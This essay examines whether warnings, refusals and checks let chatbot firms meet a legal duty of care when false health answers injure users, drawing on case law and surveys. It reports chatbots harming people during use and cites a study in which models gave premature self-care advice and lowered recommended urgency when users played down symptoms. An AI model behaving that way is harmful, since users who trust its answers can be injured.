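# Warnings, refusals and other precautions against erroneous AI answers, and whether they satisfy a duty of care

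## How wrong AI answers cause harm and what the law of negligence asks

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are false. Someone who is harmed by acting on a false answer may sue the firm behind the chatbot. Much of the case then depends on whether the firm warned its users, had the chatbot decline risky questions, or checked and corrected the answers. Lawyers discuss these precautions in terms of a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. The law of negligence enforces this duty. Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation.

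Suppose a man in his sixties takes warfarin, a prescription blood thinner, and one evening his back hurts. He asks the chatbot on his pharmacy's website whether he can take ibuprofen with his warfarin. The pharmacy chain runs the chatbot on a model it rents from an AI company. The friendly reply begins with "yes" and ends with the usual dose. But the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. He takes the ibuprofen for five days and ends up in the hospital with a bleeding stomach.

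Warfarin and ibuprofen are a well-known dangerous combination, and a good model in 2026 would very probably answer correctly about them. Errors seem more likely with rarer drugs, or when the danger depends on something particular to the patient. Still, questions about combining medicines are common. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a Seattle man with a clotting disease who had ChatGPT review his medication list along with the over-the-counter products he planned to take. In that case, ChatGPT warned him of kidney risks and possible interactions.

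### From a false answer to an injury

Four things had to happen before the man on warfarin bled. The chatbot produced an erroneous output, meaning an answer that states or implies something false. He read it, believed it enough to act on it, and then acted as if it were true. Lawyers call this last step reliance. Each precaution works at a different point in this sequence.

If the pharmacy's engineers check every reply about medicines against a database of known interactions, they can correct the false "yes" before the customer sees it. A correction made after somebody reports the error protects later customers, but it helps this one only if the pharmacy can reach him while he is still taking the tablets.

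Refusing to answer also prevents the false "yes" at the start, but the man doesn't get the true "no" that a better system would have given. He still has a sore back and ibuprofen in the cupboard, so he may ring a pharmacist, try another chatbot or just take the tablets. Whether the refusal prevented harm depends on which of these he does.

A warning leaves the false answer on the screen but can change what the user believes and does. A general disclaimer that the system can make mistakes is the same under every answer, so at most it makes the user a little warier of all of them. A specific warning is much more useful because it names the danger and what to do about it, for example "Painkillers can cause bleeding in people on blood thinners, so ask a pharmacist before the first tablet." But a model whose answer presents that combination as safe is unlikely to attach a warning about it, so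 the trigger has to be something cruder, such as the word "warfarin" in the question.

Surveys give some idea of how strong the later links are. In an early 2026 poll by the health-policy research organization KFF (2026), 69% of US adults who had used AI for physical-health advice in the past year trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. About 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but a follow-up visit helps the man on warfarin only if it happens before he takes the tablets.

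Trust is also weaker than the 69% suggests. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported in April 2026 on a Pew Research Center survey in which only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate on health. Both results are probably right, since people can trust something a fair amount without thinking it very accurate. Many people seem to half-believe the answers and use them anyway, and limited access to care and its cost seem to be part of the reason. OpenAI says seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, and about a fifth of the AI users in the KFF poll gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking a chatbot.

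Readers also cannot be counted on to catch the errors themselves, because a false "yes" about warfarin looks exactly like a true one. In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from AI tools, as were 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly. The poll did not test whether they could.

### Why firms can foresee errors they cannot pick out

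Wrong answers can resemble right ones because of how the systems work. A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given stretch of text. Developers train it on vast amounts of writing and then adjust it toward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Both stages reward text that looks like a good answer. A sentence approving ibuprofen with warfarin has the same grammar and reassuring tone as many true sentences about other pairs of medicines. Its only error is one fact about these two drugs. If the model hasn't learned that fact well, its answer will be just as fluent without it.

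Other wrong answers would be correct at another time or for another person. Medical guidance may have changed since the training data ended, or the answer may hold for most adults but not for a man with bad kidneys. Connecting the chatbot to a user's records helps with the second problem, but the records can be out of date. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of such a feature for US users, cautions that a medication may stay on the connected list after the user has stopped taking it.

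No firm can say in advance which answers will be wrong. It can be nearly certain that some will be, because so many people ask. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Other estimates are close:

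- KFF put use for physical or mental health in the past year at 32% of adults.
- KFF put use at least once a month at 29%, up from 17% in June 2024.
- West Health (2026), working with the pollster Gallup, found that one in four adults, or about 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice. That survey dates from the last three months of 2025.

The two KFF figures are consistent only if nearly everyone who ever asks does so every month. That seems unlikely, so differences in wording or sampling probably affected the figures. Roughly three in ten US adults is a fair summary.

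According to OpenAI's own figures, more than 40 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about healthcare each day in January 2026, and one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, did so each week. By July, OpenAI put the weekly figure at more than 300 million.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 100,000 of the 40 million people who ask each day gets a dangerously wrong answer. That would be 400 people every day. The firm is like a bottler who knows that a few bottles in each million will burst but not which ones. In negligence this is generally enough for foreseeability, because a court asks whether a reasonable firm would have foreseen this general kind of harm, and the firm need not have foreseen this man and this bleed. Foreseeability would also be hard for a firm to deny after publishing, as OpenAI did in July, that its chatbot "can still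 make mistakes" and that people should verify important information. Such a notice may help a firm show that it warned people, but it also shows that the firm knew its chatbot could give wrong answers.

In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, Tone (2026) points out that a newspaper can review every sentence before it prints, while an AI developer cannot review every output. Tone argues that developers facing broad liability would therefore adopt crude restrictions and might block whole subjects. This worry about incentives seems right, and it bears on whether a court should recognize a duty and how much care it can sensibly demand, but it doesn't make the errors less foreseeable.

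### Developer, deployer, user and third party

In the warfarin story, the AI company is the developer, the firm that builds the model. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the firm that offers a model to users in its own service. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The distinction matters because the two firms can do different things. The developer controls training and can measure how often the model gets drug interactions wrong, but it may not know that a pharmacy's customers are asking the questions. The pharmacy knows who its customers are and may even have the man's warfarin prescription on file. It could connect the chatbot to its dispensing records or stop the chatbot from handling medicine questions.

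The user decides what to type and whether to take the ibuprofen. In many places, a court can reduce his compensation if he was also careless, for example by ignoring the leaflet in the box.

A third party is anyone else who gets hurt, such as a father who takes the tablets after his daughter asks the question. He has not seen the answer or any disclaimer beneath it, and he has not agreed to any terms of use. Asking on someone else's behalf is also common. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else.

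### What the injured man has to prove

A claim in negligence has four elements, and the claimant must establish all of them.

A court must decide whether the pharmacy chain or the AI company owed a **duty** of care to people like him. Courts usually reason by analogy on this question, and a chatbot resembles a pharmacist in some ways and a published book in others.

The firm is in **breach** of its duty if it failed to take the care that a reasonable firm would have taken. The false answer alone does not prove this, because a careful firm's chatbot can sometimes be wrong, just as a careful doctor can misdiagnose a patient. Warnings, refusals and checks matter mostly at this stage, because the firm will cite them to show that it took reasonable care. If it did enough, it has met its duty, and the man loses even though the answer was false and he was badly hurt.

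**Causation** depends on whether he would have avoided the bleed if the firm had taken proper care. If he had been taking ibuprofen for years and would have carried on whatever the screen showed, the chatbot's error did not cause the bleed. If he complains that the firm gave no warning, he has to persuade the court that he would have heeded one.

**Damage.** He needs an actual loss. If he had taken the tablets and felt fine, he would have no claim, however reckless the answer was. The kind of loss also matters. A bleeding stomach is a physical injury, the core case. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that US negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. He argues that if a developer's negligence made an AI sales agent malfunction and defraud a customer, the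 customer would have no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine. He wants courts to widen the duty to cover such cases. The same difficulty could arise if a chatbot gave someone the wrong tax deadline and they had to pay a penalty.

Ramakrishnan also describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Claimants still try other kinds, mainly product liability, which concerns the condition of the product rather than the conduct of the firm. Someone hurt by a car with a sticking accelerator can recover from the manufacturer without showing that anyone at the factory was careless. The two product liability claims that fit chatbots best are design defect (a flaw in how the product was planned, often shown by a safer design that was feasible) and failure to warn (a missing or inadequate warning, where a proper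 one would have reduced a foreseeable risk). In many US states, courts decide both by asking what design or warning would have been reasonable, which is similar to asking about breach. Tone's description of product liability as liability without fault is therefore somewhat too simple for these claims.

The larger obstacle is that a chatbot's answer may not be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two foragers needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms in 1988 that an encyclopedia had identified as safe. As Tone recounts, the federal appeals court held that a book's paper and print may be a product but the ideas in it are not. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Claimants are still suing, and Tone cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, many of them for product liability. One claimant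 is a 55-year-old Florida pastor who blames a pulmonary embolism on bad medical advice from ChatGPT. Of the real cases Tone describes, his is about the closest to the warfarin story.

Defamation law protects reputation. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot had told the man, falsely, that a named local pharmacist lost her license for poisoning patients. He could believe this and come to no harm, and the pharmacist, rather than the man, would have a claim. In the US, the Constitution limits such claims heavily. One limit dates from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), where an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement containing factual errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award, reasoning that fear of such damages would lead speakers to censor themselves. Since then, public officials have had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly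 disregarded whether it was.

### Reducing harm and satisfying the law

Whether a precaution reduces harm is a separate question from whether it satisfies the law, though people often confuse the two. If the pharmacy puts a disclaimer under every reply and every customer scrolls past it, the number of bleeds stays the same, yet some court might still count the disclaimer in the pharmacy's favor. Conversely, the pharmacy could install the interactions database, prevent nearly all of the bleeds, and still lose in court to the man on warfarin if his case slipped through a gap that its engineers knew about and could have closed in an afternoon.

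Experiments can answer the first question by showing a warning to some people and not others, then recording what they do. The evidence for the second is in judgments, statutes and contracts. The two questions overlap at breach, because whether it was reasonable to rely on a precaution depends in large part on whether it works. But a court considers breach only if there was a duty. In the mushroom case, the court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate, so the law did not require a check that might have spared two people liver transplants.

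## Deciding whether the producer owes a duty of care

Courts usually consider duty before the other elements of negligence, because a claim can end there. The judge decides, as a question of law, whether the pharmacy chain or the AI company owed the man on warfarin a duty of care. If neither did, he loses, even though an interactions check would have caught the false "yes". Firms tend to raise this issue in a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out the case before either side has to hand over documents or call a witness.

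A firm that owes no duty of care need not take even a simple precaution such as printing a warning. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom foragers argued that the publisher should at least have warned readers either that the book was incomplete and could not be fully relied on, or that the publisher had not checked it. The judges rejected both proposals. The first would have required the publisher to examine the facts in the book, which they had just held it had no duty to do. The second was unnecessary because publishers do not guarantee the accuracy of their books. By the same reasoning, an AI company that owed its users no duty of care would not be liable in negligence for removing the warning that its chatbot makes mistakes.

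### Bambauer's three groups of cases

Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, examines the options for applying a duty of care to chatbots in *Negligent AI Speech* (2023). In the introduction, reprinted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, she writes that people have always given each other bad advice on a very large scale. On the internet, that advice came from billions of scattered speakers, and courts adapted their rules accordingly. Now, she argues, a few rich companies will supply much of it, and they are attractive targets for lawsuits.

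Bambauer sorts the cases by who gets hurt and how, as Margot Kaminski explains in a review for Jotwell, a site on which law professors discuss new scholarship:

- The AI gives a user information that leads to the user's own injury, as in the warfarin story.
- The user acts on the information and physically harms someone else, like a daughter who asks about painkillers and then hands her father the tablets.
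- The AI would have given the right answer and averted the harm, but nobody asked it.

In a lawsuit over a failure to use AI, the defendant would be someone like a pharmacist who sold the ibuprofen without running a check that a chatbot could have done in seconds. That omission becomes harder to defend as chatbots improve. But such cases concern people who could have used AI, and the firms that make it have little at stake in them.

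Suits over users who harm others are already in the courts, though the most publicized concern deliberate violence. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the plan and had no obligation to alert anyone. In another complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) summarized in April, a woman alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to her and other foreseeable victims of a user who was generating false clinical-style reports about her. She had written to the company, named the user and asked it to intervene. Such notice could also matter for factual errors, because a firm that has received three reports of the same false answer about warfarin would find it harder to argue that the next injury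 was unforeseeable.

Bambauer concludes that existing duty rules could fail to achieve optimal deterrence if courts don't modify them for AI. Optimal deterrence means roughly that firms face enough liability to take the precautions worth taking, and no more. The rules could be too broad, too narrow or both at once, depending on which analogies courts choose. To take hypothetical examples, if a court treats a chatbot like a book, the firm may owe no duty even when it knows about a recurring and dangerous error. If the court treats it like a doctor, the firm may face a professional's liability for a casual remark about vitamin C. A court that relied on the service's label could make both mistakes, holding the maker of a "health assistant" to a doctor's standard on trivial questions while excusing the maker of a general chatbot that recommended a fatal dose.

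### Books and newspapers

*Winter* is the leading case for treating chatbots like books. The publisher, Putnam, had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. Applying California law, the judges declined to make publishers check their books. They wrote that even if they had been tempted to do so, they would have been mindful of the social costs in light of the First Amendment (the US constitutional guarantee of free speech). Their footnotes list many similar cases that plaintiffs lost, including those of a nursing student who treated herself with a constipation remedy from her textbook and readers whose metalsmithing mixture exploded.

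A 1981 case in the same footnotes is closer to the warfarin example. A federal court in New York held that the publisher of the *Physician's Desk Reference*, a directory of prescription drugs, was not liable for omitting a drug warning. The court reasoned that the directory was more like a published advertisement of the products than a reference work, an argument that an AI company would have trouble making about its chatbot.

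A chatbot, like a book, supplies general information to a mass audience, and people could look up much of what they ask it in a book. If courts accept the comparison, Bambauer thinks developers will not be liable and should not be. Yet two differences seem important. First, Putnam was passing on somebody else's text, while a chatbot's answer has no outside author for the injured man to sue instead. Second, the reader of a drug guide has to work out how it applies to his own medicines. When the man on warfarin asked about his, the chatbot did that step for him and got it wrong.

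A publisher can also take on a duty voluntarily. The judges in *Winter* contrasted Putnam with *Good Housekeeping*, which a California court had held liable for a defective product that carried the magazine's guaranty seal. The magazine had itself examined the product and issued a limited warranty. A pharmacy that labeled its chatbot's answers "checked by our pharmacists" would be doing something similar.

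In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the European Union's Court of Justice considered a column in an Austrian daily that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who kept it on her ankle for about three hours had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the advice was not part of the newspaper as a physical product, so the error did not make the newspaper defective under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. A newer directive extends the definition of a product to software. The reader could still sue on the basis of fault under national law, so *Krone* is narrower than *Winter*, which rejected the negligence claim as well.

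### Charts and other products

If a chatbot is a product, the claimant's first step is easier. A manufacturer is liable for dangerous defects regardless of its relationship with the injured person, and Florida, for one, extends this liability to foreseeable bystanders, such as the father who takes the tablets.

Some printed information does count as a product. Several US courts have treated aeronautical charts, which pilots use to navigate and land, as products. *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), a California case, concerned a chart that omitted the highest ground around a landing site. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chartmaker was liable even though the mistake lay in a government landing procedure that its chart reproduced. A court might similarly reject an AI company's defense that its errors came from websites in its training data.

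The foragers compared their encyclopedia to these charts because both depict natural features and are used in dangerous activities. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, describing a chart as a highly technical tool, like a compass, and the encyclopedia as more like a book on how to use a compass. It then suggested that software which "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another highly technical tool. The court made this remark in passing in 1991 and was not considering chatbots, but the remark is useful to claimants.

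Chatbots seem to fall on both sides of this distinction. A pilot reads an altitude off a chart and flies at it without weighing the chart's ideas, and someone who asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen uses the answer in much the same way. Someone who asks why blood thinners cause bleeding gets an answer more like a chapter of a textbook. The same model produces both kinds of answer, so a court would have to either classify the whole system by its main use or look at each answer separately.

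Nina Brown, in an essay on defamation that Kaminski reviews alongside Bambauer's, looks instead at the design of the system. She argues that a chatbot is a product and that a design likely to generate defamatory statements could be defective. Her examples include training on datasets full of falsehoods, failing to test the system and taking no steps to reduce invented answers. These all happen before a user types a question, so they are easier to treat as manufacturing decisions. The same examples would apply equally well to false medical answers.

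### Advisers, strangers and children

Courts expect much more of professionals. A doctor cannot defend dangerously wrong advice to a patient by arguing that readers of books take the same risk. Chatbots resemble professionals in some ways, because they ask follow-up questions, tailor the answer to one person and often sound like a clinician. But a general chatbot has no license, cannot examine anyone and usually comes with terms that disclaim medical advice. The analogy is stronger where the firm claims expertise. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' summary of Bambauer's essay suggests that courts could come to see specialized medical or financial systems as virtual physicians or advisers, with the duties of those roles.

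Claimants are already trying to establish that producers of general chatbots owe a duty of care. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The Florida pastor similarly alleges that ChatGPT's health advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay getting care, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

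A firm can also owe a duty without being a professional. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that many US courts follow, a person who starts helping someone in need of protection must do so with reasonable care. The helper is liable if carelessness raises the risk of harm, or if the other person is harmed by relying on the help. This rule would fit the pharmacy's chatbot rather well, since the chain set it up for customers with questions about medicines. It fits a general-purpose chatbot less well, though the difference shrinks the more a firm promotes the chatbot for health questions. Even the pharmacy analogy is debatable, because courts disagree about how much a human pharmacist has to warn customers.

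Tone treats a stranger as the better comparison for a chatbot. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a business visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the operator owed him no duty, because a mentally competent adult can judge other people's words for himself. Tone also cites Bambauer's observation that courts tend to treat generally available speech as "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives some warranty.

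This seems a weak match for the warfarin case, because Yania could see the water, whereas the man on warfarin asked because he didn't know about the interaction. The producer also sells its advice by monthly subscription, which strangers don't usually do.

Bambauer's oddest analogy compares an AI system to a wandering, precocious child. Parents are not liable for everything a child does, but they may be liable for negligent supervision if they fail to anticipate the dangerous things their child might do. An AI developer is in a similar position because it has shaped the system and can restrain it, but cannot predict each sentence. Bambauer calls the analogy strained, but it might lead courts to ask what measures the developer has in place to find and reduce recurring harms. Unlike the analogies with books and doctors, it allows for a duty without treating each false sentence as the developer's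 own advice.

### *Garcia* and the rulings since

The best-known US ruling on these questions came in a case about emotional harm. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to role-playing chatbots on the Character A.I. app. His mother sued the developer, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage the judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true.

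The defendants argued that they owed no duty because they had no special relationship with the boy. The judge agreed that his mother had cited no authority for a duty based on control of the app, since Florida's cases on preventing suicide depend on physical custody. But Florida also has a much broader rule. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a duty if they are in a position to control the risk. The complaint alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, and they had released the app to the public. That was enough to give them a duty to lessen the risk or make sure that others took sufficient precautions against it.

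On this reasoning, a Florida court would probably find that the firm owed the man on warfarin a duty of care. The firm knows that some of its chatbot's answers about medicines will be wrong, and it can control which ones the chatbot gives. It might still argue that the exact way he was injured was too novel or obscure to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a *Journal of Tort Law* article about AI agents that injure people, calls that kind of reasoning a misallocation of responsibility. I doubt the argument would succeed for a drug interaction that appears in every pharmacy database.

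Conway held that Character A.I. was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". She drew on an earlier Florida case against Lyft, in which the app itself had allegedly distracted a driver. This distinction is hard to apply to a false answer, though it is easy to apply to a missing age check. The man on warfarin could describe his complaint as being about the word "yes", which is content, or about the decision to launch a pharmacy chatbot without a check for drug interactions, which is design.

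Other judges may not accept how claimants describe their case. When a family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide after the release of the series *13 Reasons Why*, their complaint focused on the recommendation algorithm. Tone recounts that the court replied that without the content there would be no claim. A court could say the same about a medical chatbot's false answer, though the missing check is at least closer to the cause of the injury than an algorithm that recommends a show.

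No appeals court ruled on these points in *Garcia*. FIRE notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The case has since reportedly settled, along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. The order is therefore one trial judge's view of untested allegations. Other courts can draw on it but don't have to follow it.

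Several decisions in 2026 let other cases proceed without settling whether a chatbot's producer owes a duty of care. In February, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought suits against OpenAI together in San Francisco. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that there are twelve, mostly about psychological harm and suicide. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that his ruling depended on the suit's overlap with related state cases.

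In a more informative case, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes with regret that the court had declined to extend product liability to those features. A claimant can therefore win in negligence even if the court rejects the argument about product status, at least where the complaint is about design.

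Outside the United States, a Canadian tribunal has found a deployer liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it held the airline as responsible for its chatbot's misinformation as for the rest of its website, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation. The duty was easier to find because the airline was dealing with its own customer, whereas a developer would have had no dealings with him. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, English courts have yet to decide how far a duty extends when people take advice directly from a chatbot. They would ask which risks the duty was meant to guard against. In *Khan v. Meadows* (2021), a doctor who failed to find that a patient carried the hemophilia gene was liable for the costs of her son's hemophilia but not of his autism.

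### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants in *Garcia* argued mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that a language model's output is speech. She thought the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining what made the output expressive.

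Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, replies that it is hard to think of anything more expressive than words written to answer a person's questions. She agrees with Conway's ruling on product status but points out that the ruling itself refers to "expressions within the app". TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues more broadly for protection in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). By contrast, the law professor Peter Salib argues that a chatbot's outputs do not communicate its makers' thoughts, any more than a child's speech is her parents' expression. In his view, the outputs get only the weaker protection that the Constitution gives to tools for speaking and listening.

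Bambauer seems right that the words are expressive, if only because readers have an interest in receiving them. But that doesn't settle whether the producer can be liable. Lyons (2026) defends the position stated in his title, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, and Bambauer also wrote in 2023 that the First Amendment creates nothing like absolute immunity, especially against negligence claims for physical harm. Fowler, Helveston and Robinson (2025), in *Influencer Speech Torts*, go further and propose that the First Amendment should not cover negligent speech that results in physical harm. That could also allow liability for the mushroom book, a step courts have so far been unwilling to take.

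Courts often consider free speech when deciding whether a duty exists. California judges, for instance, must weigh the consequences to the community of imposing a duty, and Tone's worry about developers blocking whole subjects would count against one. Conway's discussion of duty did not weigh speech, so a California court could accept everything she wrote about foreseeable risk and still rule for the developer.

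US firms may also have a defense under Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, people generally cannot sue a forum for what its users post. A chatbot has some claim to this protection when it quotes a hospital's web page word for word, but a much weaker one when it composes a false sentence itself. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) concludes that whether Section 230 applies depends on the technical details of each system, and that AI should not have categorical immunity. It also warns courts to consider which designs their rulings would reward. A rule that protected only quotation, for example, might lead firms to copy a bad source when they could have corrected it. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting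 LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) argues that Section 230 should cover language models. Yet it also describes developers' choices about training and guardrails as their own expressive decisions, which helps developers under the First Amendment but makes it harder to argue that someone else provided the content.

### How wide the duty should be

Bambauer recommends that courts deciding whether there is a duty presumptively treat AI output like Google search results or mass media. This presumption would protect most ordinary uses of chatbots, while allowing exceptions where a firm has claimed expertise or given a warranty. My main doubt is about where it puts the burden, because people ask chatbots the questions they used to take to a pharmacist. They often get a single, confidently worded answer, where a search engine would have shown ten links to compare.

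Ramakrishnan would widen the duty, including to some purely financial and emotional losses, but he doesn't think liability is enough. He calls relying on it alone "in certain respects perverse", because the prospect of being sued could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their systems' risks, and society relies heavily on them to do so. An AI company that measures how often its model gets drug interactions wrong may prevent injuries, but people suing the company could use the results as evidence. He therefore wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

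In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue for a different kind of duty, a new legal duty on providers to build models that tell the truth. They worry about "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible answers with factual errors, missing context or misleading references. Much of the damage they describe is gradual, such as the erosion of shared knowledge in science and education. They find that existing truth-telling duties in European law are mostly limited to particular sectors and professions.

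Such a duty would cover errors that fall outside negligence law because no single person can show an injury. For the same reason, regulators would have to do most of the enforcement. Someone would also have to decide what is true, which is manageable for drug interactions but much less so for history or politics. The proposed solution is to involve the public through open and democratic processes, but these would be slow and seem unlikely to keep up with the range of things people ask.

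For physical injuries, much of the disagreement is about the stage at which courts should protect useful speech. A court could recognize a duty and then protect careful firms at the breach stage, by requiring only reasonable precautions. This would answer much of the objection in *Winter*, since negligence doesn't require anyone to guarantee accuracy. But as Tone notes, even lawsuits that fail are a burden. A ruling that there was no duty can end a case in its first months, while a dispute over breach may go to a jury. With hundreds of millions of people asking health questions every week, that burden is serious. It is a better reason to reject a duty for answers about history homework than for answers from the pharmacy's chatbot, which invites customers to ask about their medicines and could have looked up the man's prescription before it replied.

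## Working out how different readers will understand an answer

If the pharmacy owes the man on warfarin a duty of care, a court still has to work out what the chatbot's answer meant to him. The same words can inform one reader, reassure another and mislead a third, so nobody can tell whether a caveat or warning is good enough just by reading it.

### One sentence and three readers

Suppose the chatbot had avoided the flat "yes" and written that ibuprofen is "usually safe in small doses". This is true of most adults.

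A pharmacist takes "usually" to refer to exceptions she already knows, such as blood thinners, kidney disease, stomach ulcers and late pregnancy. She takes "small doses" to mean roughly what the box allows. She learns nothing from the sentence, but it doesn't mislead her.

A healthy 30-year-old with a sore back reads the sentence as a yes, without thinking about exceptions. He takes two tablets and feels better. His reading is cruder than the pharmacist's, but it does him no harm.

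The man on warfarin also reads it as a yes, because nothing in it suggests that he is an exception. Its only caution, "small doses", misleads him by suggesting that the danger lies in taking too much, so he takes one tablet instead of two and thinks he is being careful. But his risk comes from combining the tablets with warfarin. A lower dose doesn't remove that risk, and he could still end up in the hospital.

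The sentence is true of adults in general, but as a reply to this man it implies something false. An expert reviewing it may miss the problem because she fills in the exceptions without noticing. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, describes an experiment in which experts and non-experts judged the same 94 ChatGPT-4 answers to incomplete health questions. The two groups agreed only 34% of the time.

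### Why readings differ

Researchers have studied vague probability words for decades, often in medicine leaflets. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. When told that a side effect was "common", patients estimated its chance at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% when given the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Patients also disagree with each other. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% of participants described a side effect that affects 1 person in 200 as "common", and only 29% chose "uncommon", the official European term.

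The models that write the answers interpret expressions of probability slightly differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 models gave for eleven such expressions with averages from 20 human studies. Most were close, but the models put "possible" at about 51% and people put it at about 37%. Even the human average is misleading, since some people take "possible" to mean almost never and others take it to mean about half the time. A man who reads that bleeding is "possible" could understand it either way.

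Most of the leaflet errors exaggerate the danger, but that doesn't necessarily make vague warnings safer than precise ones, because people don't necessarily apply the danger to themselves. Someone can believe that bleeding is common among ibuprofen users and still not expect to bleed. In an English survey, *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, the way people interpreted these words had little if any effect on how likely they thought they were to get side effects.

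Readers also draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out. If the chatbot lists alcohol, ulcers and asthma as reasons to be careful with ibuprofen, the man will reasonably assume that warfarin isn't one. An incomplete list can be more dangerous than no list, because it looks as if somebody has checked.

Users often don't mention a fact that matters to the answer. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague complaint and ran each on three models in July 2026. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". He later reveals that he has diabetes and skipped his insulin, which can cause a life-threatening buildup of acid in the blood. All three models began with home-care advice, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. In 9 of the 12 runs, the models gave self-care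 advice before the patient had answered any questions.

The researchers then instructed the models to ask the most important questions first. This eliminated the premature advice, but in the vomiting case only one of the three models asked about illness or medicines in its first reply. The four scripted cases suggest that a chatbot can ask several sensible questions and still miss the most important one, though they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. When it does, the user may assume that the chatbot has covered everything important.

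Earlier messages can have a similar effect. If the man mentioned warfarin ten minutes ago, he will assume that "usually safe" takes it into account, whether or not it does. What he writes can also change the advice itself. In a test that Hua and colleagues cite, ChatGPT Health was far more likely to change the urgency it recommended in borderline cases when told that family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide margin of error). Most of the changes were toward less urgent care.

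### How sure an answer sounds

A reader who can't check the facts may go by how confident the answer sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works. Each of the 301 participants in the US saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

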